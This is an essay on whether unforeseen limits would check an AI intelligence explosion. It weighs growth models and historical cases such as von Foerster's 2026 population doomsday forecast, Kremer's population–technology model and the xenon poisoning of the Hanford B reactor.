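# Unforeseen limits on runaway growth, and whether they could slow or stop an intelligence explosion

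## The argument from past growth, and the equations behind it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more with the next ones. The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that the first such machine would be built in the twentieth century. It was not, but the philosopher David Chalmers,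 in *The Singularity*, still takes Good's passage as the basic argument.

One objection to that "unquestionably" comes from history. Populations, epidemics and chain reactions have all fed on their own growth, and none of them has grown forever. In steps, the objection runs like this:

1. Every past process that fed on its own growth met a check.
2. Often nobody had foreseen the check.
3. Recursive self-improvement is a process of the same kind.
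4. So something will check recursive self-improvement too.
5. And the check will come before AI is dangerously capable.

Step 5 does not follow from step 4. Knowing that growth will meet a limit does not tell us when or at what level, so at least three outcomes are possible. The limit may be a delay, in which growth slows until someone finds a way around the obstacle and then picks up again. It may be a harmless ceiling, which stops growth for good at a level that threatens nobody. Or it may be a late ceiling, which also stops growth for good, but only after AI has become dangerous. The reassurance in step 5 is justified only if the limit is a harmless ceiling.

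Step 2 widens the gap, because if nobody foresaw a limit, nobody knew beforehand how high it was. A critic who predicts an unnamed obstacle therefore lacks the best way to show that it will appear early.

Step 4 is close to certain, at least for growth that uses up matter and energy. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space within reach after a time t grows at most as t³, and exponential growth eventually exceeds any cubic function. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, concludes that exponential growth must eventually give way to something slower. He is less sure about knowledge, where the physical limits are very high. A one-kilogram system a metre across can hold at most around 10⁴³ bits. The computer designer Jeff Hawkins raised a similar objection about hardware. He argued that computers that design faster computers would speed up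 progress for a while, but that there are limits to how big and fast computers can be. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections with answers, replies that such limits exist but are far above us.

The growth at issue here is open-loop, meaning that it feeds on itself and nothing is designed to measure it against a target and restrain it. Control engineers call a system open-loop if it acts without measuring its own result and correcting for it. A toaster on a timer is open-loop, unlike a heater with a thermostat. A growing population does contain a loop in the everyday sense, since more people have more children, but an engineer would still call it open-loop because no device compares the number of people with a target and adjusts the birth rate. Open-loop growth can still slow down, for example when food runs short or a market fills up. Any effect that weakens a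 growth process as it proceeds is damping, and the level at which damping stops growth is the ceiling.

### Three critics

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis defends the boldest form of the argument. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that natural growth contains no exponentials, only S-curves whose early part looks exponential. He was arguing against the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects a "singularity", a point of explosive technological change, around 2045. Kurzweil accepts that exponentials turn into S-curves (step 4), but he rejects step 5 because he thinks the bend will come after the singularity, too late to matter.

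Modis looks for the "knee" of a growth curve, the moment when growth begins to have serious effects on society. He puts it at 7 to 13 percent of the final ceiling for cumulative US oil production, transistors per microprocessor and world population. Growth from knee to ceiling would then be at most 14-fold, which he considers too little to be alarming. Modis is the only one of these critics who really tries to get from step 4 to step 5, but his argument is weak. He placed each knee on a curve whose ceiling he had already drawn. For oil he chose the early 1930s because cars had by then replaced almost all horses in personal transport, but another historian could choose a different decade.

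His AIDS forecast is better evidence. He fitted an S-curve to US data up to 1988 and predicted that AIDS would level off at 2.3 percent of all deaths. Other forecasts at the time ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic, and data from the following decade supported his. But his curve showed the process almost complete by 1994, so growth had probably already begun to slow in the data he used.

Modis's latest work, *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), lists fourteen milestones from the domestication of fire to AI. He assumes that all are equally important, and that importance is the change a milestone brings multiplied by the wait for the next one, so shorter waits mean bigger changes. The changes from the first thirteen milestones fit the bell-shaped slope of an S-curve. The fit places AI near the peak of the bell and a less consequential cluster of inventions around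 2050. Thirteen hand-picked points are thin evidence, and Modis calls the method a heuristic.

Modis's method also has a track record, though the comparison is loose because his earlier list of milestones was longer and began with the big bang. In 2012 the method put the peak of change in the mid-1990s and the next milestone in 2033. The 2026 paper puts the peak later, in the early twenty-first century, and dates the AI milestone to 2023. The exponential Modis was arguing against did much worse, since it implied a new milestone every six days by 2022.

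Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, claims less. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and denied only that it would run away. His central argument is diminishing returns. Suppose each generation of AI improves by half as much as the one before: the improvements never stop, yet the system never gets beyond doubling its original intelligence. The arithmetic is right, but the ceiling depends heavily on the fraction. If the first improvement adds half the starting level and each later one is 90 percent as large as the last, the total approaches six times the start; at 99 percent it approaches 51 times. So a critic would need to know the fraction, and Walsh does not offer an estimate. (The philosopher David Thorstad also argues from ideas getting harder to find, as the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*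 of his critique explains.)

Walsh also attacks the counterpart of step 3 in Good's reasoning, the assumption that a machine good at intellectual tasks will be good at improving its own intelligence. He observed that deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech but had done nothing to improve deep learning. That was a fair observation in 2016, but in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) lists AI systems that helped to write the code for new AI systems and ran experiments to improve them, though he counts these as minor examples. Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to the maximum, and little reason to think that the maximum is far above it, which leaves step 5 open.

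The software engineer Steve Newman comes closest to the historical argument set out above. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, written in the days of GPT-4, he describes a company that invests its profits in research, which raises its profits, until it makes everything on Earth. No real company has done this, because a dollar of research may return less than a dollar. If a firm spends $10 million a year making widgets and pays $5 million for a process that is 3 percent cheaper, it saves only $300,000 a year and takes more than sixteen years to recover its money, so the feedback loop exists but fizzles out. He adds that teachers teach future teachers and better chips help design better chips, but neither process has run away. Over billions of years, no recursive process on Earth has spiralled completely out of control.

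Newman does not treat this record as proof, and he allows that AI could be the first exception. Some of his own examples support the other side. He writes that an invasive species spreads until it covers all the territory available to it, and that limit comes too late to protect whatever lived there before. Newman expected progress in generative models to flatten well short of superhuman general intelligence, then resume once researchers found ways to add abilities such as memory. Such a plateau would be a delay, possibly one of several. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, likewise model AI development as a series of S-curves.

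### The equations

Most of the disagreement fits into one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the size of whatever is growing (people, infections, AI capability), dA/dt is how fast it grows, k is a constant that sets the pace, and r measures how strongly size feeds back into growth. Ord describes this equation as a common way to model recursive self-improvement. His own models also include the time each round of the loop takes.

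The pattern of growth changes at r = 1. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate of 10 percent a year. If r is exactly 1, the percentage rate stays constant and every doubling takes just under 7 years. This is exponential growth. If r is below 1, the percentage rate falls as the quantity grows. With r at one half, for example, the first three doublings take about 8, 12 and 17 years. If r is above 1, the percentage rate rises as the quantity grows, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. This is hyperbolic growth. With r = 2, the first doubling takes 5 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the first ten years.

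Using a hyperbolic model does not require believing that growth will become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes this, and expects a real process to depart from the formula before the date when it reaches infinity. A hyperbola may still describe growth well over a huge range of sizes before it fails. Sandberg makes a similar point against economists who choose their equations to rule out explosive growth, arguing that a model can be accurate for now and break down later. Many believers in a singularity claim only exponential growth, as Walsh notes, so showing that growth cannot become infinite does not refute them.

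An r below 1 is easy to mistake for a ceiling. With r at one half, the quantity in the example is still 36 times its starting size after a century, and it goes on growing without any upper bound. Diminishing returns of this sort rule out an explosion but put no cap on how capable AI becomes. For a cap the equation needs damping, and the simplest version is the logistic equation:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/C)

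C is the ceiling. While A is far below C, the bracket is almost 1 and growth is nearly exponential. Damping reduces the growth rate by 1 percent when A is a hundredth of C, by 50 percent when A is half of C, and by 100 percent when A reaches C. The result is the S-shaped logistic curve, or sigmoid, which is steepest at its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling. Damping can also be added to growth with r above 1, so even a hyperbolic explosion may end in a plateau.

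### Two ceilings, one beginning

Suppose two quantities start at 1, follow the logistic equation, and at first double every year. One has a ceiling of 100 and the other has a ceiling of 1,000,000.

| Year | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 24 | 32 |
| 7 | 56 | 128 |
| 10 | 91 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 100 | about 512,000 |

After three years the two quantities differ by less than 7 percent, even though their ceilings differ by a factor of ten thousand. With perfect data, someone could still tell them apart. Curves with ceilings of 10,000 and 1,000,000 would be much harder to distinguish, because at year three they differ by less than a tenth of a percent.

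The problem is worse in practice because a forecaster has to estimate the underlying growth rate from the same data. A third quantity might have the high ceiling but grow by 95.5 percent a year while the others double. For the first three years it would stay within 2 percent of the curve that will stop at 100, but by year ten it would be above 800.

Sandberg and Armstrong (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, found the same problem in time-series forecasts. S-curves often fit past data impressively but tend to predict poorly unless the data cover both sides of the inflection point. The paper attributes this to growth data carrying little information about the damping term. Modis had this problem with world population. He reports that the data since 1950 fit a logistic curve that approaches about 9 billion by 2040. When he fitted the whole period since the time of Christ, he got a ceiling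 of 1.75 trillion, nearly two hundred times higher, with an uncertainty of up to 75 percent either way. He reasonably called a forecast that distant closer to fiction than to science, but both curves come from the same method.

The errors also tend to underestimate growth. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) warns that fitting programs flatten an S-curve as early and as low as their constraints permit, and advises forecasters to favour the fit with the highest ceiling. When a sigmoid fitted to a young trend shows growth about to end, the result may partly reflect this bias.

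The example also contradicts the rule that at most a fourteenfold increase remains, because at year ten the quantity with the high ceiling stands at 1,023 and can still grow nearly a thousandfold. Modis would reply that growth cannot have a serious impact on society until it has covered at least a tenth of its course. But the impact of a thousand of something depends on what a thousand of it can do, not on the eventual maximum. For intelligence, even the meaning of a factor of 14 is unclear, because, as Walsh points out, growth that is exponential on one scale is linear on the logarithm of that scale.

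In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that all exponentials flatten eventually, but not necessarily when someone happens to be analysing them. The best way to predict when one will flatten is to understand the process behind it. For an epidemic, that means knowing how quickly the disease spreads, how likely patients are to recover and how many people can still catch it.

History can help with this if we know the mechanism behind each case, not just the shape of its curve. To find the mechanism, we can ask what fed the growth, what checked it and who had foreseen that, how far growth had gone by then, and whether anyone later overcame the limit. Step 5 depends on how far growth had gone. If someone later overcame a limit, it only delayed growth, even if it looked final at the time.

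## World population and the doomsday predicted for November 2026

World population is the best-known case of growth that seemed to follow a hyperbola. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated in *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*, that the population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. A month before that date, DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, put the population at around 8.3 billion. He added that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about too few births.

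### Why growth might speed up with numbers

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his two co-authors started with the equation *dN/dt = aN*, where *N* is the size of the population and *a* is yearly births per person minus yearly deaths per person. If *a* stays constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually assume that *a* decreases as *N* rises, because crowded animals compete for food and predators find them more easily. If *a* decreases linearly with *N*, the population follows the logistic curve, as fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes roughly do.

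The paper makes the opposite assumption for humans. Animals that communicate poorly have to compete with one another, but people can form coalitions. If the coalitions keep merging, humanity ends up as a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition can protect its members better and raise their standard of living, so *a* should rise with *N*. The mathematician Hart (2026) explains in *News just in* that people have an advantage over bacteria because they can think.

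In the general growth equation, this means that r is above 1. The solution is

N = K / (T − t)^m, with m = 1/(r − 1)

where t is the year, T is the year in which the formula reaches infinity, and K is a constant. To find K, T and m, von Foerster and his co-authors collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They removed estimates that seemed to copy one another, left 1958 out of the calculation, and fitted the curve by least squares. The result was

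N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with an uncertainty of 5.5 years either way on the date. The estimates typically lay about 7 percent from the curve. The exact day was a joke: 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

An exponent of 0.99 corresponds to an r of about 2.01, so a population twice as large adds about four times as many people each year. Each doubling therefore takes about half the remaining time. In 1960, with 67 years to go, the formula put the next doubling 34 years away and the one after that 17 years later.

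To show how stable the trend was, von Foerster and his co-authors worked out what earlier rulers could have predicted from the population evidence of their own time. Charlemagne could have dated doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But extended backwards, the formula gives a population of one about 200 billion years ago, when the highest estimates they knew of for the age of the universe were around 24 billion years. The formula therefore could not have held for all of the past, and nobody had a reason to expect it to hold forever.

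The margin of 5.5 years also understates the uncertainty. It measures how precisely the 24 estimates determine the date if the formula is right, but doesn't include the chance that the formula stops applying. The date becomes much less certain when later data are included. In an interactive version of the model in *End of the world in 2026?*, a doomsday around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17, also fits reasonably well.

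### When the trend broke

The table compares the formula with United Nations (UN) estimates of the real population, both in billions.

| Year | Formula | Real population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

For three decades, world population was higher than the formula predicted. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", one of several follow-ups listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*. Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead in 1994. By 2000 it was about 10 percent below the prediction, and by 2020 the formula gave more than three times the real number.

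Writers disagree about when the trend ended. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to lose accuracy around 1993, while the essayist Scott Alexander puts the break at about 1960. The dates differ mainly because total population responds slowly to a change in the growth rate, so anyone watching only the total would have noticed the slowdown a generation late. The real growth rate peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 percent a year and has since fallen below 1 percent. For the formula to hold, the rate had to keep rising, from 1.5 percent in 1960 to 3.7 percent in 2000 and 14 percent in 2020. This required rate overtook the real one in the mid-1970s, but the real population was by then so far above the formula's figure that the formula took another twenty years to catch up.

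### Fewer children than people could feed

Famine was the limit on population growth that most people feared. When the paper appeared, TIME's report on it, *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, observed that food technology in advanced countries had kept well ahead of population. Von Foerster and his co-authors agreed that people would keep finding ways to feed themselves, and they expected crowding to be the problem. Growth slowed because births fell, from an average of about five per woman in the early 1960s to little more than two now. Birth rates fell to the lowest levels in rich countries, where parents could most easily have fed more children.

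Demographers call this sequence the demographic transition. Better medicine, sanitation and food first reduce deaths while families stay large, so population surges. Later, couples have fewer children and growth slows. The economist Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, attributes the recent decline to modern life, which has made it cheap to have no children and expensive to have a third. This damping is unusual because wealth, which speeds up growth in the coalition argument, helped to slow it past a certain point.

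Nobody knows yet how high world population will go. The United Nations (2024) expected it to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, although its forecasters had repeatedly been too early in predicting that falling fertility would level off. In August 2026 Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimated that world fertility had dropped below the replacement rate, the number of children per woman that keeps a population constant in the long run. They expect population to peak in 2056, about three decades before the UN does (Aris, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, 2026). Their model puts the peak at 9 billion, according to a Chinese news report (红星新闻, *新研究*, 2026).

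In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko (2025) expects world population to peak as early as 2030, at 8.23 billion. His forecast deserves less weight because it lacks a mechanism. He rounded off the hyperbola with a formula that automatically places the peak in the year when the hyperbola would have reached infinity. The 8.23 billion figure also looks doubtful because the UN already puts the population at about 8.3 billion, though Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which are slightly lower.

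### Who saw it coming

Demographers had described the mechanism long before 1960. Warren Thompson sorted countries by their stage of falling death and birth rates in 1929, and Frank Notestein of Princeton set out the theory of the transition in 1945. So specialists objected when *Science* printed a formula that did not allow for falling fertility. Ansley Coale, Notestein's colleague at Princeton, wrote to the journal in 1961. Sciencing's *How A 1960's Physicist Predicted The World Is Going To End* calls the debate that followed rich and at times petty. The journal printed two batches of letters, and von Foerster and his co-authors replied in 1962 with an article on the difference between "projections" and "forecasts". In the subtitle of their original paper, they had already made the prediction conditional, writing that population would approach infinity if it grew as it had over the previous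 two thousand years.

Von Foerster and his co-authors also proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold world population at a chosen level, as a thermostat holds a temperature. This would have meant cutting the birth rate roughly in half, to an average of just above two children per family. They mentioned laws and heavy taxes on larger families as possible means, but expected the task to be extraordinarily difficult.

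Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The formula does leave this out, but the paper names the right variable and very nearly the right family size. Von Foerster and his coauthors did not foresee that most of the change would happen without a world authority to arrange it. Some governments intervened, most forcefully China with its one-child policy, but fertility also fell in countries that never tried anything similar.

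The anniversary revived the question of what von Foerster had meant. In October 2026 *Science* published a retrospective by the economist Javier Birchenall, *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Luis Rocha (2026) credits Birchenall with recovering the model's originality, early successes and final failure, but thinks he missed that the paper was partly a joke. Von Foerster had told Rocha it was a tongue-in-cheek way to urge people to act on population growth before finite resources limited it. Rocha thinks the larger point was that forecasts from past data fail in complex systems, because such systems adapt and regulate themselves.

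Rocha is probably right about the joke, but his claim about self-regulation goes further than the evidence. Fertility has not settled at the level that would keep population constant. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found it still trending downwards in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of long-term stabilisation in any of them, 红星新闻 reports. Population growth therefore slowed without feedback to stabilise it, and the slowdown may carry population past a plateau into decline.

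Rocha's point about forecasting also weakens the historical objection to an intelligence explosion. If predictions from past data fail for adaptive systems, the prediction that every runaway process will be checked in time can fail too. In this case, specialists had foreseen the kind of check, but the people extrapolating the curve had left it out, and nobody knew at what population it would take effect. Population has grown from about 3 billion to more than 8 billion since the paper appeared, and a ceiling in the twenty-first century comes very late for the many species that humans had already displaced.

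### The year the singularity was cancelled

In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), Alexander extends the story from population to the whole economy. He calls the essay very speculative and credits most of its good ideas to conversations with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He argues that for most of history the world economy took less and less time to double, on a trend that pointed to infinite output early in the twenty-first century. Around 1960, the doubling times stopped shrinking. Alexander's explanation is that economic growth had always depended on a loop in which more people had more ideas, better technology produced more food, and more food supported more people. The loop broke when richer parents stopped having more children.

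The economist Michael Kremer had put the older part of this loop into equations in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). His model needs two assumptions. Each person has the same chance of inventing something whatever the size of the population, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. The level of technology A therefore grows at a percentage rate proportional to population:

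(1/A) dA/dt = gN

where g measures how inventive people are. Kremer's other assumption comes from Thomas Malthus, the English economist who held that population rises until food runs short. Population then stays at whatever level the current technology can feed. If a 1 percent improvement in technology feeds b percent more people, population grows b times as fast as technology:

dN/dt = bgN²

This is hyperbolic growth with r = 2, almost exactly what von Foerster and his co-authors had found by fitting a curve.

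If the Malthusian link fails and N stays constant as technology improves, the right-hand side of the first equation is constant. Technology then grows exponentially, with r = 1, and its percentage growth rate no longer rises. Kremer included the demographic transition in a fuller version of his model by letting population growth fall once incomes are high enough.

Industry could replace some of the missing people with machines. A tractor does the work of many farmhands, but, as Alexander puts it, tractors can't invent things. Money could still pay for more people to go to college, but that produces researchers slowly and stops working once everyone suitable has gone. AI could change this, because a company with more money could run more AI researchers. If they did the work of human researchers, even without being much more intelligent, wealth would again produce researchers and restore the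 feedback loop. Alexander expects another bottleneck to appear eventually, but thinks things could get very strange first.

On this reading, the same event capped population but only delayed technology. A critic who cites the failed doomsday as evidence that runaway growth does not last has to show that AI progress depends on the link that broke, and the number of AI systems does not depend on how many children couples want.

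### How well the evidence supports this reading

Kremer found that from prehistory until about 1960 population generally grew faster when it was larger, as his model requires. He also tested the model without fitting a curve. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from Europe, Asia and Africa. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. By the time European ships reconnected the regions, Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. Everyone on Flinders Island had died out. This order fits the model, but there are only five regions, and the larger continents also had more plants and animals worth domesticating.

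The ancient figures give weaker support because nobody counted the world's population in the time of Christ, and every early point is a modern estimate. Alexander's economic figures don't add much independent evidence either. He holds that income per head was about the same everywhere until around the year 1000. For most of history, his world output is therefore roughly population multiplied by a constant, so a hyperbola in one will also appear in the other.

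Yakovenko refitted the population record from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that no single hyperbola fits it. In his fits, population grew roughly exponentially until about 3000 BCE, somewhat faster than that until about 1700, and hyperbolically only from 1700 to 2000. The curve for the years before 1700 reaches infinity in 3130, so a forecaster in 1700 with these figures would have missed 2026 by about 1,100 years. According to the 1960 paper, Elizabeth I could have predicted the date to within 110 years a century before that. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700, when the speed of population growth roughly quadrupled, to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

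Alexander and Christiano, by contrast, suggest that the Industrial Revolution did not disturb the long-run trend in total output. Alexander concedes that this depends on judging heavily transformed graphs by eye and setting outliers aside. Yakovenko's result is compatible with the feedback loop itself, since his equation for the period before 1700 also contains a term that grows with the square of population. But it refutes the idea that the loop ran at a constant strength for thousands of years and broke only once. If factors outside the loop could make its strength jump around 1700, outside factors may also explain the slowdown after 1960.

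The Russian researcher S. V. Tsirel disputes Kremer's assumption that people everywhere are equally inventive. Tsirel argues that most inventions came from a few places in special periods, such as ancient Greece, Song dynasty China and Renaissance Italy, while huge regions invented very little. If institutions matter that much, population is a poor predictor of discoveries, and the number of AI systems might be as well.

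A recent economic study by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott seems to contradict Alexander more directly. It found that lower birth rates have not reduced economic output, according to Straus in *Andrew Scott on Baby Busts and Growth Booms*. But a country with few births can still use inventions from everywhere else. Kremer's model is about the number of inventors in the whole world, so differences between countries provide little evidence for or against it.

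Alexander himself notes that a growing share of people became researchers after 1960, so wealth went on producing researchers even as it stopped producing larger families. Growth still did not accelerate, which is the most serious difficulty for his argument. A shortage of researchers can therefore be only part of the explanation, and the rest may be that each discovery takes more research effort than the last. AI would supply researchers without making discoveries easier. For growth to become hyperbolic again, the number of AI researchers would have to rise faster than the effort each new discovery requires.

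## Nuclear chain reactions: the Hanford reactor and the bomb

Kremer's feedback loop between people and ideas has to be reconstructed from modern guesses about ancient populations. In a nuclear chain reaction, physicists can measure the feedback directly. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases energy and two or three new neutrons, and these can split more nuclei. Some of the new neutrons escape, and others disappear into atoms that do not split. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. (This is a different k from the pace constant in the general growth equation.)

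If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If k is exactly 1, it stays level, and if k is above 1, it grows exponentially. Its speed also depends on the generation time, l, which is the average time from one generation of neutrons to the next. When k is close to 1, the number of neutrons after t seconds is

N = N₀ e^((k − 1)t/l)

where N₀ is the number at the start. A training page from the IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency, works through a case with k = 1.012 and a generation time of 60 millionths of a second. The neutrons multiply about sevenfold in a hundredth of a second and almost 500 million-fold in a tenth. After a full second the formula gives a factor of 7 × 10⁸⁶, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so something must interrupt the growth long before then. A much smaller surplus is still too fast for a human operator. With k = 1.001, the example in BYU's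 *Lecture 19 notes* grows 117-fold in one second.

Reactors are controllable because a few neutrons arrive late. When uranium-235 splits, 99.35 percent of the neutrons are "prompt", meaning that they come out at once. The other 0.65 percent come from the radioactive decay of the fragments, on average about 12.5 seconds later. DOE's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993), a handbook from the US Department of Energy, works out the average generation time for a reactor whose prompt generations take 0.00005 seconds:

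0.9935 × 0.00005 + 0.0065 × 12.5 ≈ 0.081 seconds

The delayed neutrons, fewer than one in a hundred, therefore make the average generation about 1,600 times longer. In the Canadian reactors described in *CANDU Fundamentals* (2004), prompt generations last longer, at 0.001 seconds, and the delayed neutrons lengthen the average about 85-fold. If k is 1.0005, power in such a reactor doubles in about two minutes. With prompt neutrons alone, it would double in 1.4 seconds.

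The late neutrons limit the growth rate only while the reaction depends on them. At k = 1.003, the prompt neutrons alone have a multiplication factor of 0.9965, so the reaction would die out without the late ones. Once k passes about 1.0065, the reactor is "prompt critical": the prompt neutrons can sustain the growth by themselves, and their short generation time determines its rate. Operators therefore keep k in a narrow band above 1, and the growth rate rises abruptly at the band's upper edge.

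### The reactor that kept stopping

The B Reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, was the first big production reactor. The chemical company DuPont built it to turn uranium into plutonium for the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to make an atomic bomb. Its planned power was 250 megawatts. The physicist Enrico Fermi loaded the first piece of uranium on 13 September 1944. Shortly after midnight on 27 September, the reactor was running at a higher power than any earlier chain reaction, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

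After about three hours the power began to fall. To compensate, the operators gradually withdrew the control rods, which absorb neutrons, until the rods were all the way out. By the evening of the 28th the reaction had stopped completely, though other accounts imply that this happened a day earlier. By the next morning the reaction had started again, and the operators had to push the rods back in to control it. Then it stopped a second time. The pile had reached about 9 megawatts, less than 4 percent of the power DuPont had designed it for.

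The cause was a chain of radioactive decays. About 6 percent of fissions produce tellurium-135, which decays into iodine-135 within a minute or so. Iodine-135 absorbs few neutrons, but half of it decays within 6.6 hours into xenon-135, which absorbs them very strongly. Physicists measure this absorption in barns, a unit for the size of the target a nucleus presents to a neutron. DOE's *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993) gives 2.6 million barns for xenon-135. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, Babcock, a DuPont chemist, recalled a figure of 3.5 million and said the strongest absorber previously known was at about 50,000.

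Xenon damps the reaction with a delay. Higher power makes more iodine, which decays into xenon hours later, and the xenon pushes k below 1. Once the reaction stops, no new iodine forms. The remaining iodine keeps producing xenon for a while, but xenon has a half-life of about nine hours, so k eventually rises back above 1. The next run makes more iodine, and the cycle repeats.

Crawford Greenewalt, who directed DuPont's technical work on the project, plotted the decline on logarithmic paper that night and got a straight line. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Control Room*, he recalls concluding that it had to be a radioactive decay. People at the site suspected the cooling water, or nitrogen from the air, but the physicist John Wheeler explains in Web of Stories' *More detailed account of the Hanford problems. Fermi's agreement* that the timing required two nuclei,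 a harmless "mother" and a poisonous "daughter", each lasting several hours. He looked for a matching pair on a chart of known nuclei and found iodine and xenon. Babcock remembered three candidate pairs, with a team to calculate each, and said that he plotted the points for xenon himself and they fell on the measured curve. Fermi, who was usually sceptical, accepted the result. According to Wheeler, the analysis took one day.

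Whether this counts as an unforeseen limit depends on how specific the foresight has to be. Wheeler's job was to think of ways the reactor could go wrong, and he had worried about fission products that absorb neutrons. He had calculated that none would matter much if its absorption cross-section was below about 150,000 barns, three times the largest then known. He and Babcock visited the smaller reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to look for signs of such a poison. The operators there had not calibrated their instruments well enough to tell, and Babcock decided not to press them because he needed to stay on good terms. *Calculation of xenon in a Hanford pile* (1952) confirms that the designers allowed for strongly absorbing fission products without knowing which ones they would be.

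Wheeler had foreseen this kind of limit, but nobody had predicted which nucleus would cause it, how strongly that nucleus would absorb neutrons, or that it would shut the reactor down. Babcock recalled that Fermi had called such a strong absorber almost impossible. Smaller reactors had given little warning because they ran at lower power and so produced less xenon. A process can therefore meet a new limit just by growing, which supports the critics of an intelligence explosion.

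### Why it cost only months

The early design had 1,500 channels for uranium, but DuPont had built 2,004, so the engineers could overcome the xenon by adding fuel. In late November they restarted the reactor with about 1,600 channels loaded and ran it at 125 megawatts. The first irradiated uranium came out on Christmas Day, according to Atomic Archive. With every channel loaded, the reactor reached its full 250 megawatts on 4 February 1945, a little over four months after the first shutdown.

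Participants disagree about who deserves credit for the spare channels. In Web of Stories' *That Xenon and Iodine Business*, Wheeler credits George Graves, a DuPont engineer who had questioned him about everything that might go wrong. One letter in Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up* says the smaller design dated from a time when uranium was scarce, and reports a colleague's recollection that Fermi first proposed 2,004 channels. Another letter to Physics Today credits Hood Worthington of DuPont, who had insisted on a one-third margin, as chemical engineers normally did.

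In Babcock's account, DuPont nearly left out the extra fuel holes. The steel and masonite shield blocks, through which workers would insert the fuel, were almost ready to leave the factory, and nobody could have bored new holes once the blocks reached Hanford. On a Saturday afternoon, Babcock spent about twenty minutes explaining to the manufacturing managers why the reactor needed more fuel. He argued that instruments, safety rods and slightly oversized tubes were each using up some of the reactor's small surplus of neutrons. His argument did not depend on a new neutron-absorbing poison. The managers agreed after learning that the change would take about a week. Some scientists thought DuPont was being too cautious.

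If the managers had refused, Babcock thought, the reactor would probably have made no more than 100 grams of plutonium a day at first, instead of the planned 250. Output would have risen gradually as the reactor burned away other impurities. By his estimate, then, the lack of spare channels would only have lengthened the delay caused by the xenon. A much stronger poison or a much smaller reserve could have made the reactor useless.

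Overcoming a limit by pushing harder can be dangerous if the limit later disappears. The engineers had added enough fuel to outweigh the damping from xenon, but they had not removed the damping itself. When the reactor started up after a long stop, it contained the extra fuel but hardly any xenon, so its power could rise faster than the designers had intended. The operators could hold it back only because DuPont had also installed nine control rods where theory had called for about three.

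Hanford's plutonium went into the bomb that destroyed much of Nagasaki in August 1945, less than a year after the reactor first stopped.

### A limit that comes too late

A reactor has operators who measure the power and move the rods, but a bomb's chain reaction is open-loop. Conventional explosives or a gun-like mechanism bring the material together so that prompt neutrons alone multiply rapidly. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) gives a typical k of about 2.3. At that rate, a chain reaction starting from a single fission would take about 67 generations to split every atom in a kilogram of uranium. Each generation takes about a hundred-millionth of a second, so the whole process would take less than a millionth of a second.

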